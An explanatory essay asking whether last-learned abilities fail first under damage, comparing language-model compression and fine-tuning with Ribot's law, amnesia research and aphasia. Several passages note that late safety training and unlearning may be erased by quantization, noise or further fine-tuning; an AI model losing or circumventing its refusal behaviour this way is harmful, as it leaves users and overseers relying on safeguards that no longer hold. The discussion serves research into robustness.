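# Are the last-learned behaviours the first to break under perturbation?

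## What does it mean for the last-learned to break first?

The reverse-order claim is that a damaged brain or machine loses abilities in the reverse of the order in which it learned them. It began as an idea about human memory, when the French psychologist Théodule Ribot proposed a law of this kind in the nineteenth century. Later writers applied it to language loss and dementia. The question now also arises for artificial neural networks, where it has practical consequences. Developers of language models mostly teach them to refuse harmful requests near the end of training. If the claim holds for these models, refusal would be among the first behaviours lost when somebody compresses a model, runs it on faulty hardware or trains it further, and the model could keep most of its other abilities.

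Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what "last" and "first" mean.

### Training and damage

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called its weight. During training, when the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A language model has billions of weights, and its abilities share them, so damage to the weights can affect many abilities at once, some more than others.

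Models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model spends weeks or months learning to predict text from an enormous number of examples. Post-training then makes the resulting base model usable. Developers train it to imitate good answers, reward outputs that people rate highly, and train it against prompts that attackers might try. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developers intend.

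A perturbation is any change to a trained system that is not aimed at the behaviour in question. In brains, perturbations are injuries and diseases. In language models, four kinds of perturbation matter most.

- Weight noise adds a random value to each weight. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, who damaged eight models in seven different ways, scaled the noise to the spread of the weights it disturbed.
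- Pruning sets some weights to zero, or removes whole units or layers. It may pick its targets at random or by some estimate of how little they matter.
- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it to a coarse grid.
- Further fine-tuning is additional training of a finished model on new data, such as a company's own documents.

People prune and quantize models to make them cheaper to run. Noise is mainly a research tool, though hardware can produce something like it. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists quantization, noise and hardware faults among the ordinary changes that may be enough to weaken safety behaviour.

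Weight noise, pruning and quantization disturb the weights without giving the model anything to learn. The better compression methods do use some text to judge which weights to protect (Wang and Bagci used 128 passages of 512 tokens, or word pieces), but this doesn't train the model towards a new goal. Further fine-tuning does, because it changes the weights to fit the new data. What the model loses in the process, usually called catastrophic forgetting, depends partly on what that data contains. An ability that disappears under fine-tuning may therefore have been fragile, or it may only have conflicted with the new data.

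### Three senses of "late"

Stage order is lateness by training stage, as when safety training follows pretraining. The stages can differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly documented family of models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of selected material such as mathematics and code, then 50 or 100 billion tokens that train the model on long documents. Post-training follows in three rounds: imitation of worked answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Safety training is small as well as late, with safety prompts making up 89,642 of the 2,268,468 prompts (about 4%) in the imitation round for the smaller reasoning model.

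The model's explicit refusal training comes before its reinforcement learning round, which uses mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat but has no safety category. Some of the model's mathematical training is therefore more recent than its explicit refusal training. On a strict reading of the reverse-order claim, the newest mathematics would be at risk before the refusals.

In acquisition order, a skill is late if the model masters it after other skills within one run on mixed data, even though examples of all of them could have appeared from the start. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed 91 small tasks through the pretraining of models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. The models learned copying first, then simple string operations and fact extraction, and later multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning. The order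 was much the same from model to model, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs, where 1 would mean identical orders. This agreement appeared when mastery meant passing a fixed accuracy, but not when it meant reaching some fraction of the model's own best score.

Image classifiers show the same regularity. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found that networks of different designs learn the same examples first. The order in which a network learns examples is distinct from the order in which a trainer presents them, although the presentation order can affect the learning order. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020), reversing the usual easy-to-hard presentation made a network learn the harder images earlier.

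Lateness can mean task order, the position of a task in a sequence trained one after another. A typical experiment, like those in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026), trains a network on task A, then on task B, and measures how much of A the network has lost. Here the perturbation is the training on B itself. The network loses what it learned first, the opposite of what the reverse-order claim predicts, but this is almost inevitable because training on B is still improving B while A decays. Testing the claim on a task sequence requires a further perturbation after B, followed by a comparison of A with B.

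A result about one of these orders need not carry over to another. Suppose pruning first removes the skills a model mastered late in pretraining. Examples of those skills were available throughout, so the model learned them late because they were hard. Refusals may be easy to produce and still come late, because developers schedule them late. Results about task order may not carry over to stage order either. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 models before and after various kinds of further training and found far less forgetting than experiments on task sequences had suggested. Real training stages differ from laboratory tasks in size and in how much they overlap. For instance, Olmo 3's developers put some instruction data into the middle of training to prepare the model for later stages.

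### Which ability broke first?

An ability breaks first if it suffers the larger relative loss at the same dose of damage. Raw accuracy is a poor measure of that, because on many tests a model that knows nothing still gets a good share of the questions right. Wang and Bagci therefore use a chance-corrected score:

c = (a − chance) / (a0 − chance)

Here a is the damaged model's accuracy, a0 is its accuracy before damage, and chance is the accuracy expected from guessing. An undamaged model has c = 1, and one that performs at chance has c = 0.

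Suppose task A is a yes/no test, so chance is 50%. Damage lowers accuracy from 80% to 65%, so c = (65 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.5, and half the ability is gone. Task B requires a written answer that nobody could guess, so chance is 0. Its accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, so c = 40/60, or about 0.67, and a third of the ability is gone. Task A broke first, even though it lost only 15 points and task B lost 20.

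The same reversal appears in published work. Wang and Bagci re-examined an earlier study in which the model Mistral-7B was tested on handling longer inputs. Its score had dropped by 34.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written answers, and by 20.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. After correction for chance, MMLU had lost 70% of its above-chance score and GSM8K 48%. Wang and Bagci could recompute 13 published fragility rankings, and in nine of them the gap between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed when they corrected for chance or compared only tasks with the same answer format.

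Guessing also distorts a count of individual answers that turned from right to wrong. Harmon and colleagues point out that if two models guess at random on yes/no questions, 25% of the answers will appear to have been forgotten between one model and the other, though neither knew any of them. They also caution that a model that makes a new error may still have the knowledge but no longer produce it under that prompt, a possibility that no correction removes.

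The score c is unstable when a0 is close to chance, because the denominator is then tiny. Wang and Bagci therefore kept only tests on which the intact model had covered at least 40% of the distance from chance to a perfect score (70% accuracy on a yes/no test). Refusals are also hard to score because they have no obvious guessing rate. A sensible zero would be how often the model refused before safety training. Even then, an evaluator has to decide how to count a badly damaged model that produces gibberish, since it has stopped refusing without starting to help.

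Two abilities in the same damaged model receive the same dose, because the damage to both is identical. Doses are harder to compare across methods, because there is no natural way to convert a noise level into a number of bits. Wang and Bagci matched most doses by their effect, choosing settings at which the average corrected score on a set of calibration questions fell to 0.95, 0.85 and so on down to 0.08. It also makes sense to compare abilities at several doses, since one may hold up under mild damage and then collapse under heavier damage.

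### What else comes with being late

Behaviours learned late tend to differ from those learned early in ways other than timing, and any of these differences could make the late ones break first, even if timing itself had no effect.

Frequency of practice is the most obvious confounder. Wang and Bagci counted how often each country and its capital occur together in a large open collection of training text. More common pairs tended to survive damage longer in all eight models, with a median rank correlation of 0.42. A model probably also learns rare facts later, so a researcher who looked only at the time of learning could mistake an effect of rarity for an effect of learning late.

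Difficulty also affects fragility. Each extra number in a sum made arithmetic more fragile in all 20 comparisons. Matching two tasks on accuracy does not fully control for difficulty, because a model can score 90% on both and be far more secure on one of them. The answer margin, meaning how much more probable the right answer is than the most probable wrong one under the undamaged model, predicted fragility better than accuracy did.

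The amount of training is hard to separate from its timing, even in experiments designed to study timing. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced safety data at the start of a 600-billion-token run, after 20% of it, or after 60%. They used the same data sources each time, but a model that starts earlier also sees more safety data by the end, so an advantage for an early start could come from either the timing or the amount.

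A late-learned behaviour may also break first because learning it changed the weights very little, rather than because it was learned late. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, studied unlearning, which is late training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. With methods that also try to preserve the model's general usefulness, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% once their weights were stored in 4 bits. Unlearning typically uses very small steps, with peak learning rates of about 0.00001 or less, while the original training of Llama 3 8B used 0.0003. Rounding can erase such small weight changes whenever they were made. Zhang and colleagues propose taking larger steps, which would make the changes bigger without making them any earlier.

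The answer format can also affect which behaviour seems to break first. Wang and Bagci asked the same questions in four answer formats and estimated how fast performance decayed as damage grew. Under random damage, performance decayed 1.5 times as fast when the model had to write the answer as when it chose among given answers, 2.5 times as fast when it had to put the answer in a simple data format, and 8 times as fast when it had to write the answer twice. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the write-it-twice format broke the required template, and most of those outputs still contained the right answer. If an evaluator tests refusals with free text and knowledge with multiple choice, refusals may therefore fail first for reasons unrelated to when the model learned them.

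### What a clean test would hold fixed

The best comparison is between two models that differ only in when they learned the same behaviour. Both should be trained on the same examples the same number of times, tested in the same answer format, and perturbed in the same way. They should have the same score and margin before the perturbation, and learning the behaviour should have changed their weights by a similar amount.

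Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) come close in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They trained small language models on exactly one pass through a fixed body of text about music, varying only how much of it came during pretraining and how much in a separate stage afterwards. They then fine-tuned every model on chemistry in the same way. Because the total amount of music text was constant, extra music data could not explain differences in how much the models retained. But models that saw more of the text early did worse on music just before the chemistry fine-tuning began. In a companion experiment, the researchers continued the separate music stage until the models stopped improving, which brought the starting scores nearly level but let the total amount of music training vary. It seems difficult to hold both constant at once. The two experiments together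 are more informative than either alone, particularly since models with equal scores before the fine-tuning could retain quite different amounts after it.

A test that compares two *different* behaviours also needs some models trained in one order and some in the other, because one task can harm another without being harmed in return. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, fine-tuned models on mixtures of question types written from a single set of neuroscience papers. In a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing an average question type with definitions raised accuracy on questions that combine several facts by 5.3 points, while adding the combined questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. An experimenter who always taught definitions first might attribute a loss in accuracy on them to the training order when it came from the interaction between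 these two question types.

The tests should include at least one perturbation that does not involve training on new data, because with fine-tuning alone we cannot tell whether an ability broke because it was fragile or because it conflicted with the new training.

Researchers can't control the order in which a patient learned things or how much the patient rehearsed them. The newest memories have usually had the least rehearsal, and a word learned at forty is likely to be rarer than one learned at four.

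## Does amnesia take the newest memories first?

Ribot had no controlled comparisons either. He built his law from doctors' published accounts of their patients and set it out in *The Diseases of Memory* (1881). Most of the evidence came from dementia, which he thought followed the same course whatever disease caused it. In these accounts, patients first lost their memory of recent events. They then lost what they had learned, such as languages and professional knowledge, along with their personal recollections, those of later years before those of childhood. Feelings and affections went later, and habits went last. People who had lost their judgement could still dress themselves, keep regular mealtimes and play cards, sometimes with great skill.

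The best-known part of Ribot's law of regression is that "the new dies before the old". He explained this mainly by repetition. In his view, a recent event leaves a faint impression, has seldom been recalled and has few links to other memories, whereas people have recalled their old memories hundreds or thousands of times. He also thought that a child's nervous system fixes impressions unusually well. He dismissed the idea that memories lie in the brain in layers, like rock strata, with disease working down from the top.

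The other part of the law is that the complex is lost before the simple. Ribot followed the English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson, whom he credited with showing that nervous disease takes voluntary functions first and automatic ones last. According to *An Introduction to the Life and Work of John Hughlings Jackson*, Jackson saw the nervous system as a hierarchy of three levels built up by evolution, and disease as "dissolution", or evolution in reverse. He set out the idea in his 1884 *Croonian Lectures on Evolution and Dissolution of the Nervous System*. Ribot expected the same order in language disorders, and later writers turned this into a rule about which language a bilingual speaker keeps.

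The two parts of Ribot's law can conflict. A card game learned at thirty is newer than any childhood memory, yet by Ribot's account the habit of playing it outlasts the memory. The date of learning seems to matter in his theory mainly because older memories tend to be simpler and better rehearsed.

Dementia was also a poor test of the law. Ribot noted that degenerating nerve cells can't hold new impressions, so a patient who can't recall yesterday's events may never have stored them. Neurologists now call this failure to store new memories anterograde amnesia, and the loss of memories from before the damage retrograde amnesia. Only retrograde amnesia can test the reverse-order claim, because a memory must be stored before it can be lost.

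Ribot's most detailed evidence of that kind was a case published in 1835. An army officer fell from his horse in Paris and forgot the previous few days, though he recognised his friends and knew the day of the week. About ten hours later he stopped forgetting what people told him. He then clearly remembered a foot injury from before the accident, but only vaguely remembered visiting Versailles the day before. By the next morning he could recall what he had done in Versailles and a letter he had found that evening, but still nothing of the morning of the fall. The older memories had come back first, consistent with the law, but they spanned only a few days, and Ribot admitted that he had found few other cases like it.

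### Measuring a gradient

Amnesia has a temporal gradient when the chance of losing a memory depends on the memory's age. To measure a gradient, researchers need memories of known age that people haven't refreshed since forming them. They also need to test people before and after the damage, which is rarely possible when the damage comes from an accident.

Electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), which treats severe depression by passing a current through the brain to set off a seizure, solves the second problem because doctors schedule it in advance. For the first problem, Squire, Slater and Miller (1981), in *Retrograde Amnesia and Bilateral Electroconvulsive Therapy*, used 25 television programmes that had run for only one season between 1967 and 1974. The programmes came from three periods and had similar audience ratings across them. Eighteen patients described what they remembered of the plots,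 characters, actors and episodes. After five treatments, they recalled significantly less about the newest programmes, which were one to three years old, but their memory of the older ones was unaffected. An earlier study by the same group, published in 1975, found that ECT impaired recent memories but spared those at least four years old.

Other tests in the 1981 study showed a less clear pattern. Questions about public events showed that ECT at first disrupted memories from many years earlier as well.

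Most of the losses were temporary. About seven months after treatment, the patients' recall of the newest programmes was no longer measurably worse than before treatment. Ten patients also answered questions about their own past and news events. On three recent events, they gave 15.5 details before treatment, 5.5 shortly afterwards and 8 at the seven-month follow-up. Much of the lasting loss concerned the day they entered hospital, on average 11 days before treatment began. On older events, they gave 42 details before treatment and 40 at follow-up.

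A memory that comes back can't have been erased, so ECT must have blocked access to most of what the patients forgot. It may also have destroyed some of what they had learned in the days or weeks before treatment, or kept it from settling. *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering* (2004) notes that Ribot had considered both loss of the record and loss of the ability to revive it, and thought that nobody could yet decide between them. So even a clear temporal gradient may reflect how easily people can reach their memories rather than how many survive.

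In animal experiments, the researcher also decides when the learning happens. Kim and Fanselow (1992), in *Modality-specific retrograde amnesia of fear*, gave rats foot shocks to teach them to fear both a tone and the place where the shocks happened. They then damaged the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobes, in different rats 1, 7, 14 or 28 days after the training. Rats with damage after one day lost their fear of the place, while rats with later damage kept a significant amount of it. All the rats still feared the tone.

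This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of a memory's age. All the rats learned the same thing in the same way, so differences in content or in the amount of training can't explain the result. Ordinary forgetting can't explain it either, because it would have weakened the older memories more. But the experiment also shows that the effect is narrow, since the same damage in the same rats spared another memory of the same age.

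Other tasks gave different results. *Memory consolidation, retrograde amnesia and the hippocampal complex* (Nadel and Moscovitch, 1997) lists 17 animal studies that varied the delay between learning and damage to the hippocampus or nearby structures. Nine of them had at least one condition with a flat loss, meaning one that was about the same at every delay. Flat losses were most common in tasks that depend on the hippocampus from the start, such as navigating a water maze. In one set of experiments, damage 36 weeks after learning still impaired the memory. Later experiments with rats found flat losses even for fear of a place, so some of the graded results may be due to the strength of the initial learning or the way the experimenters damaged the hippocampus.

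### How far back human gradients run

In a 2002 review, the psychologist Alan Brown pooled studies of amnesic patients' memory for each past decade. Patients scored about 48% as well as healthy people on the most recent decade and about 73% as well on the fourth or fifth decade back. This seems to strongly support Ribot, over a far longer period than a few days or years.

Ketonis, McClelland and colleagues (2024), in *Human retrograde amnesia and memory consolidation*, argued that Brown's figures may count some recent memories as lost when they never formed, because many of the patients had progressive diseases. The same problem can arise when the date of damage is known. H.M., whose surgeons removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, did better in one study the further back the questions went. But the two most recent decades in that study came after his operation,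 when he could hardly form new memories, and he showed no loss for the decade before the operation. Brown had also given a study of one patient the same weight as a study of many, and had counted some patients more than once.

Ketonis and colleagues kept only patients whose amnesia had a clear single onset, excluded any period affected by anterograde amnesia, and weighted the results by the number of patients. They counted a result as fitting Ribot's gradient if patients' scores rose towards those of healthy people as the memories got older. The gradient did not fit 68% of the data from decade-by-decade tests, or about 55% of the data from tests of patients' memory for their own lives.

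These percentages probably overstate the case against the reverse-order claim, which is about how far damage lowers memory below its undamaged level. In recall of public events, for example, healthy people's scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell by 0.12 with each decade further back, while patients' scores fell by only 0.03. Ketonis and colleagues did not count this as a Ribot gradient because patients' scores did not rise for older events, but the damage had lowered their scores less on those events. When the researchers measured the gap between patients and healthy people, as Brown had done, it narrowed for older memories in eight of nine kinds of test.

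A narrowing gap could also result from the choice of questions, though. Test writers have to choose old events that healthy people can still remember, and these are likely to be the more memorable ones. Many will also have come up repeatedly in the decades since. Questions about old events may therefore test stronger memories than questions about recent ones, and patients would then do better on them even if a memory's age had no effect.

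Some results don't fit Ribot's pattern on either measure. When patients were asked to recall particular incidents from their own lives, their scores changed by 0.03 from one period of life to the next and healthy people's scores changed by 0.01 in the other direction, so the deficit was nearly constant. Ribot's pattern was more common after damage to the hippocampus and temporal lobes. In the decade-by-decade tests, other patterns were more common after damage to the midbrain or the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and damage to the thalamus produced both about equally. Ketonis and colleagues suggest that many of the flat losses are failures to retrieve memories, which would affect old and new ones alike.

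### Consolidation

The standard explanation of the gradient is that memories gradually come to depend less on the hippocampus. Different parts of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, register the sights, sounds and other elements of an experience. Within seconds or minutes, the hippocampus binds these elements into one memory. At first the person can't recall the event without the hippocampus. Over a longer period, the connections between the elements in the neocortex grow stronger, until the neocortex can retrieve the memory alone. Damage to the hippocampus therefore destroys memories that haven't completed this process and spares those that have.

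*A Mathematical Model of Forgetting and Amnesia* (2013) puts the idea in a formula. The strength of a memory of age t is

r(t) = r1(t) + r2(t)

where r1 is the contribution of the hippocampus and r2 that of the neocortex. Complete damage to the hippocampus removes r1 and leaves r2. Suppose that a recent memory has r1 = 10 and r2 = 1, while an old one has r1 = 1 and r2 = 5. In a healthy person the recent memory is stronger, by 11 to 6. After the damage the old one is stronger, by 5 to 1. The model thus accounts for what Ribot called the paradox of memory, that the memories which are normally clearest can be the first to go.

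A small simulation by Alvarez and Squire, which Qi Zhang (2026) describes in *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings*, produces the same effect. It has two "cortical" areas of eight units each and four units that represent the hippocampus and its surroundings. The network learns pairs of patterns, and the four units link the two halves of each pair. When the researchers disabled those units soon after training, the network was given the first half of a pair and could only guess at the second. When they waited until the direct links between the cortical areas had strengthened, the same damage had no effect on recall.

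In 1995 the psychologists and neuroscientists James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed a reason why a brain would store things twice, now known as the theory of complementary learning systems. A network that learns something new quickly, without reviewing what it already knows, is prone to catastrophic forgetting. Learning slowly from many mixed examples avoids this and also lets the network pick up what the examples have in common, but a network that learns this way can't remember a single event after one exposure. In their theory, the hippocampus stores individual events at once and then replays them to the neocortex, which learns from them a little at a time, mixed in with other experience. Recent memories are vulnerable because the neocortex hasn't finished learning them.

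Very long gradients are hard to explain with the standard account. Nadel and Moscovitch reviewed patients with damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas, and found that the loss of personal episodes often reached back 25 to 40 years, and sometimes over a whole life. They point out that for much of history, most people would have died before consolidating any such memories. Differences between kinds of memory are also hard to explain with this account. Patients' loss of facts about public events covered a shorter period and had a clearer gradient than their loss of personal episodes, and they lost little ordinary vocabulary. One patient could define "AIDS" and "telecom", words that came into use during years from which he had lost his personal memories.

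### Multiple traces

Nadel and Moscovitch proposed a different explanation, the multiple trace theory. In their theory, as in the standard account, the hippocampus quickly stores a kind of index, which points to the parts of the neocortex that registered an event. But in theirs the index never becomes redundant. Whenever a person recalls the event, the hippocampus stores a new trace of it, with its own index to much of the same information. Old memories that people have often recalled therefore have many traces, scattered through the hippocampus. The brain also extracts facts that recur across the traces and stores them elsewhere, so somebody can know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without remembering how they learned it. Recalling the details of a particular occasion, including where it happened, always requires the hippocampus.

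A simplified model shows how this produces a gradient. Suppose that damage destroys each trace independently with probability p, and that one surviving trace is enough for recall. The chance of losing a memory with n traces is then p^n. If p is 0.5, the chance of loss is 50% for a memory with one trace and about 3% for a memory with five. If damage destroys the whole hippocampus, p is 1 and every such memory is lost, whatever its age. The loss of personal episodes should therefore be graded after partial damage and flat after complete damage.

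The patients in Nadel and Moscovitch's review fit this fairly well. Those with large lesions mostly had flat or nearly flat losses of personal episodes, while two patients with damage confined to one small part of the hippocampus lost little or nothing. Early reports on H.M. described a graded loss of 15 years, but later researchers tested how fully he could relive particular events and found a severe loss with no gradient.

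Still, the theory has difficulties of its own. Kim and Fanselow's rats had no further training after the first day, so the theory works only if the animals somehow reactivated the memory in the following weeks, or if the memory changed into a form that no longer needed the hippocampus. The theory is also hard to refute with evidence from patients. Two people with large lesions had equally severe memory loss across 25 to 30 years but retained some older memories, and a supporter can always say that some of the hippocampus must have survived.

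Recent work suggests that where the hippocampus is damaged matters, as well as how much. *CA2/3-dependent stability of frontal mnemonic representations predict episodic deficits in human amnesia* (Miller, Hickling and colleagues, 2025) studied 18 people with amnesia after damage centred on a small region of the hippocampus called CA2/3. These patients had lost memories of their own lives from before the damage. Brain scans showed that activity patterns in parts of their frontal lobes had also become less stable during recall, and in one of these areas the stability predicted how well people remembered. This fits the view that the hippocampus continues to help with recall, but it doesn't show that this is true for memories of every age.

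Damage to other parts of the brain can reverse the gradient. Nadel and Moscovitch cite patients who remembered recent events better than distant ones. These patients had semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of words and concepts.

### Does a trained network have anything similar?

Both theories attribute the gradient to something that happens after learning, either strengthening in the neocortex or the storing of new traces. The standard account also requires damage to a structure that new memories depend on more than old ones do. A standard neural network has neither feature. Its weights don't change after training stops, so quantizing it a month later removes the same abilities as quantizing it on the first day. Nothing in it corresponds to the delay in Kim and Fanselow's experiment. It also has no separate store for recent learning, and weight noise or quantization usually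 affects weights throughout the model.

While training continues, later learning may well damage earlier learning. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (2014) points out that simple models in which new memories overwrite old ones predict the opposite of Ribot's gradient, with the newest memories surviving best. To produce the gradient, researchers have added replay. In one model, the network replays its memories after learning each new one, giving each an equal share of the time on average. Early memories become stronger because they are replayed more. The first memory gets all of the first session, half of the second, a third of the third and so on. After 100 memories, the first has had about 5.2 sessions of replay, the fiftieth about 0.7 and the last 0.01.

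Language models can get a similar effect from their training data. If the data mixture stays the same throughout pretraining, a skill that the model masters a tenth of the way through is practised for the other nine tenths, while one it masters near the end gets very little practice. Acquisition order could therefore produce a gradient like Ribot's without any process like consolidation. Wang and Bagci's finding that models retain more common country-capital pairs for longer is at least consistent with this.

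When behaviours are ordered by training stage, the effect depends on what the later stages contain. Almost any text gives a model practice in grammar, but post-training may never mention the capital of a small country that the model learned about early in pretraining. That fact is old but not well rehearsed, so Ribot's explanation gives no reason to expect it to outlast refusals. Refusals may get little practice too, as in the last round of Olmo 3's training. If rehearsal protects old memories, including refusal examples in every later round might also protect refusals, even though the model learned them late.

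## Do people with aphasia lose what they learned last?

Aphasia is a language impairment caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. It can affect speaking, understanding, reading and writing. A stroke is a better test than the dementia cases Ribot relied on because it happens on a known day, usually decades after the person learned to speak. Researchers have looked at whether people with aphasia lose speech sounds, words and, if they are bilingual, whole languages in the reverse of the order in which they learned them.

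### Speech sounds

In 1941 the linguist Roman Jakobson proposed that people with aphasia lose speech sounds in the reverse of the order in which children acquire them. Linguists call this the regression hypothesis. It concerns contrasts, the differences in sound that distinguish words, such as t and s in "tip" and "sip".

Stops are sounds like t, which a speaker makes by blocking the air completely and then releasing it. Fricatives are sounds like s, which a speaker makes by letting air hiss through a narrow gap. Children usually master stops first, and many say "tun" for "sun" until they can manage the s. Jakobson argued that a child can't have fricatives without stops, and he thought the same was true of the world's languages. If he was right, brain damage could take away a patient's fricatives and leave the stops, so that the patient went back to saying "tun", but it could never take away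 the stops and leave the fricatives.

In this argument, fricatives are learned later and lost earlier than stops because they require an extra ability on top of whatever stops require. Learning them later isn't what makes them fragile. Suppose that damage destroys whatever stops require with probability 0.2 and, independently, destroys the extra ability with probability 0.2. Patients then lose stops in 20% of cases and fricatives in 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. These percentages would be the same if the patients had learned both kinds of sound on the same day.

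Later studies of patients' errors supported part of the hypothesis. In the early 1970s the linguist Sheila Blumstein analysed the sound errors of patients with several kinds of aphasia. The patients mostly replaced a sound with one that differed from it in a single feature, and the replacement was more often simpler than more complex. Linguists working on French have also found that children and aphasic speakers change difficult words in similar ways, by dropping, adding or substituting sounds.

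But patients often mispronounce a sound on one attempt and get it right on the next, so they must still have it, unlike a young child who hasn't learned it yet. They seem to have trouble accessing the sound, as with the memories that came back after electroconvulsive therapy. Simpler sounds also tend to be easier to pronounce and more common, and either could explain why patients fall back on them.

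Some kinds of aphasia don't look like a return to childhood. People with Broca's aphasia speak slowly and with effort and leave out much of the grammar, which is at least a little like a toddler's speech. But people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently while making little sense, and children don't go through a stage like that.

Passive sentences can help separate the effects of complexity and frequency. They are generally hard for people with Broca's aphasia, and linguists had attributed this to the extra grammatical steps that a passive requires. *Broca's biases in modern aphasiology* (Martínez-Ferreiro and Norvik, 2026) describes a counterexample in Standard Indonesian, where passives are formed in a similar way but are far more common. Indonesian speakers with Broca's aphasia retain passives about as well as active sentences, so practice may protect a structure even when it is complex.

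### Words

Age of acquisition is the age at which a person learned a word. Researchers estimate it by asking adults when they think they learned the word, or by testing which pictures children of different ages can name. They then ask people with aphasia to name pictures and check whether the errors fall mostly on the late-learned names.

People with aphasia often do lose what they learned last. In Rodríguez-Gascón's *Lexical Access in Spanish-Speaking Individuals with Post-Stroke Anomia*, 11 people who had trouble finding words after a stroke made more errors on words people usually learn later, and on less familiar words. Marc Brysbaert and Andrew Ellis reviewed the evidence in 2016 and concluded that people with aphasia are more likely to keep the words they learned early.

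The difficulty is that early words are also common ones. Children learn "dog" before "anchor", and adults go on saying "dog" more often. One way to separate the two effects is to compare early and late words that are equally frequent. The other is regression, which estimates the effect of each property while holding the rest constant:

accuracy = b0 + b1 × age of acquisition + b2 × frequency + b3 × imageability + …

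Imageability is how easily a word calls up a mental picture. If b1 still differs from zero when the equation includes the other properties, age of acquisition predicts accuracy independently of them.

Brysbaert and Ellis expected gradual learning to produce an age-of-acquisition effect and a frequency effect of roughly the same size, because the brain improves with practice and perhaps becomes less plastic as it ages and stores more. They also expected words learned early to have an additional advantage when a person has to get from a meaning to a word, as in naming a picture. The meanings of these words may be richer and better connected, or the links from the meanings to the words may be stronger.

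Some studies don't find the additional advantage for early-learned words in picture naming, where it would be expected. The regressions in *Noun and verb processing in aphasia* included frequency, familiarity, word length and several other properties. For picture naming after a stroke, imageability was the only significant predictor, and it explained 4% of the variation in accuracy. Age of acquisition was significant only when patients matched pictures to words, a task that didn't require them to produce the word. In that task, age of acquisition and imageability together explained 12% of the variation. Crepaldi, Che and colleagues (2012), in *Lexical-Semantic Variables Affecting Picture and Word Naming in Chinese*, found that age of acquisition strongly predicted how well people read words aloud, but not how well they named pictures.

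These conflicts may arise because the predictors are closely related. When words learned early are also common, familiar and easy to picture, a modest set of pictures can't establish which property is responsible, and a different set may lead to a different conclusion.

Controlling for frequency doesn't fully control for practice either. Suppose a 63-year-old learned one word at 3 and another at 13, and has used each the same number of times a year since learning it. A count of current use would give the two words the same frequency, but the person has used the first for 60 years and the second for 50, so the first has had 20% more practice.

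The difference between early-learned and late-learned words may exist before the damage. *Mapping the neural correlates of the effect of psycholinguistic variables* lists early acquisition among the properties that make naming faster or more accurate in healthy people as well as in patients. A healthy person may name both a dog and an anchor correctly but take longer over the anchor. If a stroke then weakens both words equally, only "anchor" may become too weak to say. In this case, the late word breaks first because it was already less secure, like an answer with a small margin in a language model.

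Bilingual speakers allow a cleaner comparison because they have two names for the same thing. Someone who grew up speaking Spanish and started English at school may have learned "perro" at two and "dog" at ten, and a researcher can test both names with one picture.

### Languages

For bilingual speakers, Ribot's law predicts that the first language will survive a stroke best. In 1895 the French doctor Albert Pitres proposed that the language a person knew and used best before the injury would survive, regardless of when they had learned it. The two rules make the same prediction for people who still mainly use their first language, but different predictions for people who have come to use a later one more, for example after emigrating.

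The largest comparison is by Kuzmina, Goral and colleagues (2019), in *What Influences Language Impairment in Bilingual Aphasia?* They collected cases from 65 studies published between 2000 and 2018 and analysed 119 people who had had a single stroke. For each person, they divided the share of test items correct in the first language by the share correct in the second. The average ratio was 1.10, so people scored about 10% higher on average in their first language.

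Earlier reviews had mostly found equal damage to both languages. In one, the linguist Michel Paradis classed 61% of 132 cases that way. Kuzmina and colleagues point out that 99 of the 132 cases came from two studies of people who had learned two closely related languages early in life, Catalan and Spanish or Galician and Spanish. They therefore separated people who had learned their second language before age seven from those who learned it later. The table gives each group's average ratio, with the number of people in brackets. Some people's language use before the stroke was unknown.

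| Second language learned | Everyone | Used first language more | Used both equally | Used second language more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before age 7 | 1.00 (44) | 1.13 (5) | 1.04 (21) | 0.86 (13) |
| At age 7 or later | 1.16 (75) | 1.20 (22) | 1.12 (31) | 1.06 (11) |

Both rules get some support. At every level of second-language use, the first language had a larger advantage among people who learned the second one late. In both age groups, that advantage was smaller among people who used the second language more. The strongest support for Pitres's rule comes from the 13 early learners who mainly used their second language, who were significantly better in it. The 11 late learners who mainly used their second language were neither better nor significantly worse in it. Several of these groups were small, and among late learners the differences between levels of use were not statistically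 significant.

The early learners are a problem for the reverse-order claim. They had learned one language after the other, starting the second at about age four on average, yet as a group they did equally well in both. Being learned second was apparently not enough to make a language more fragile. Whether the person learned it in early childhood seems to matter more, though a four-year gap may be too short for order to have much effect.

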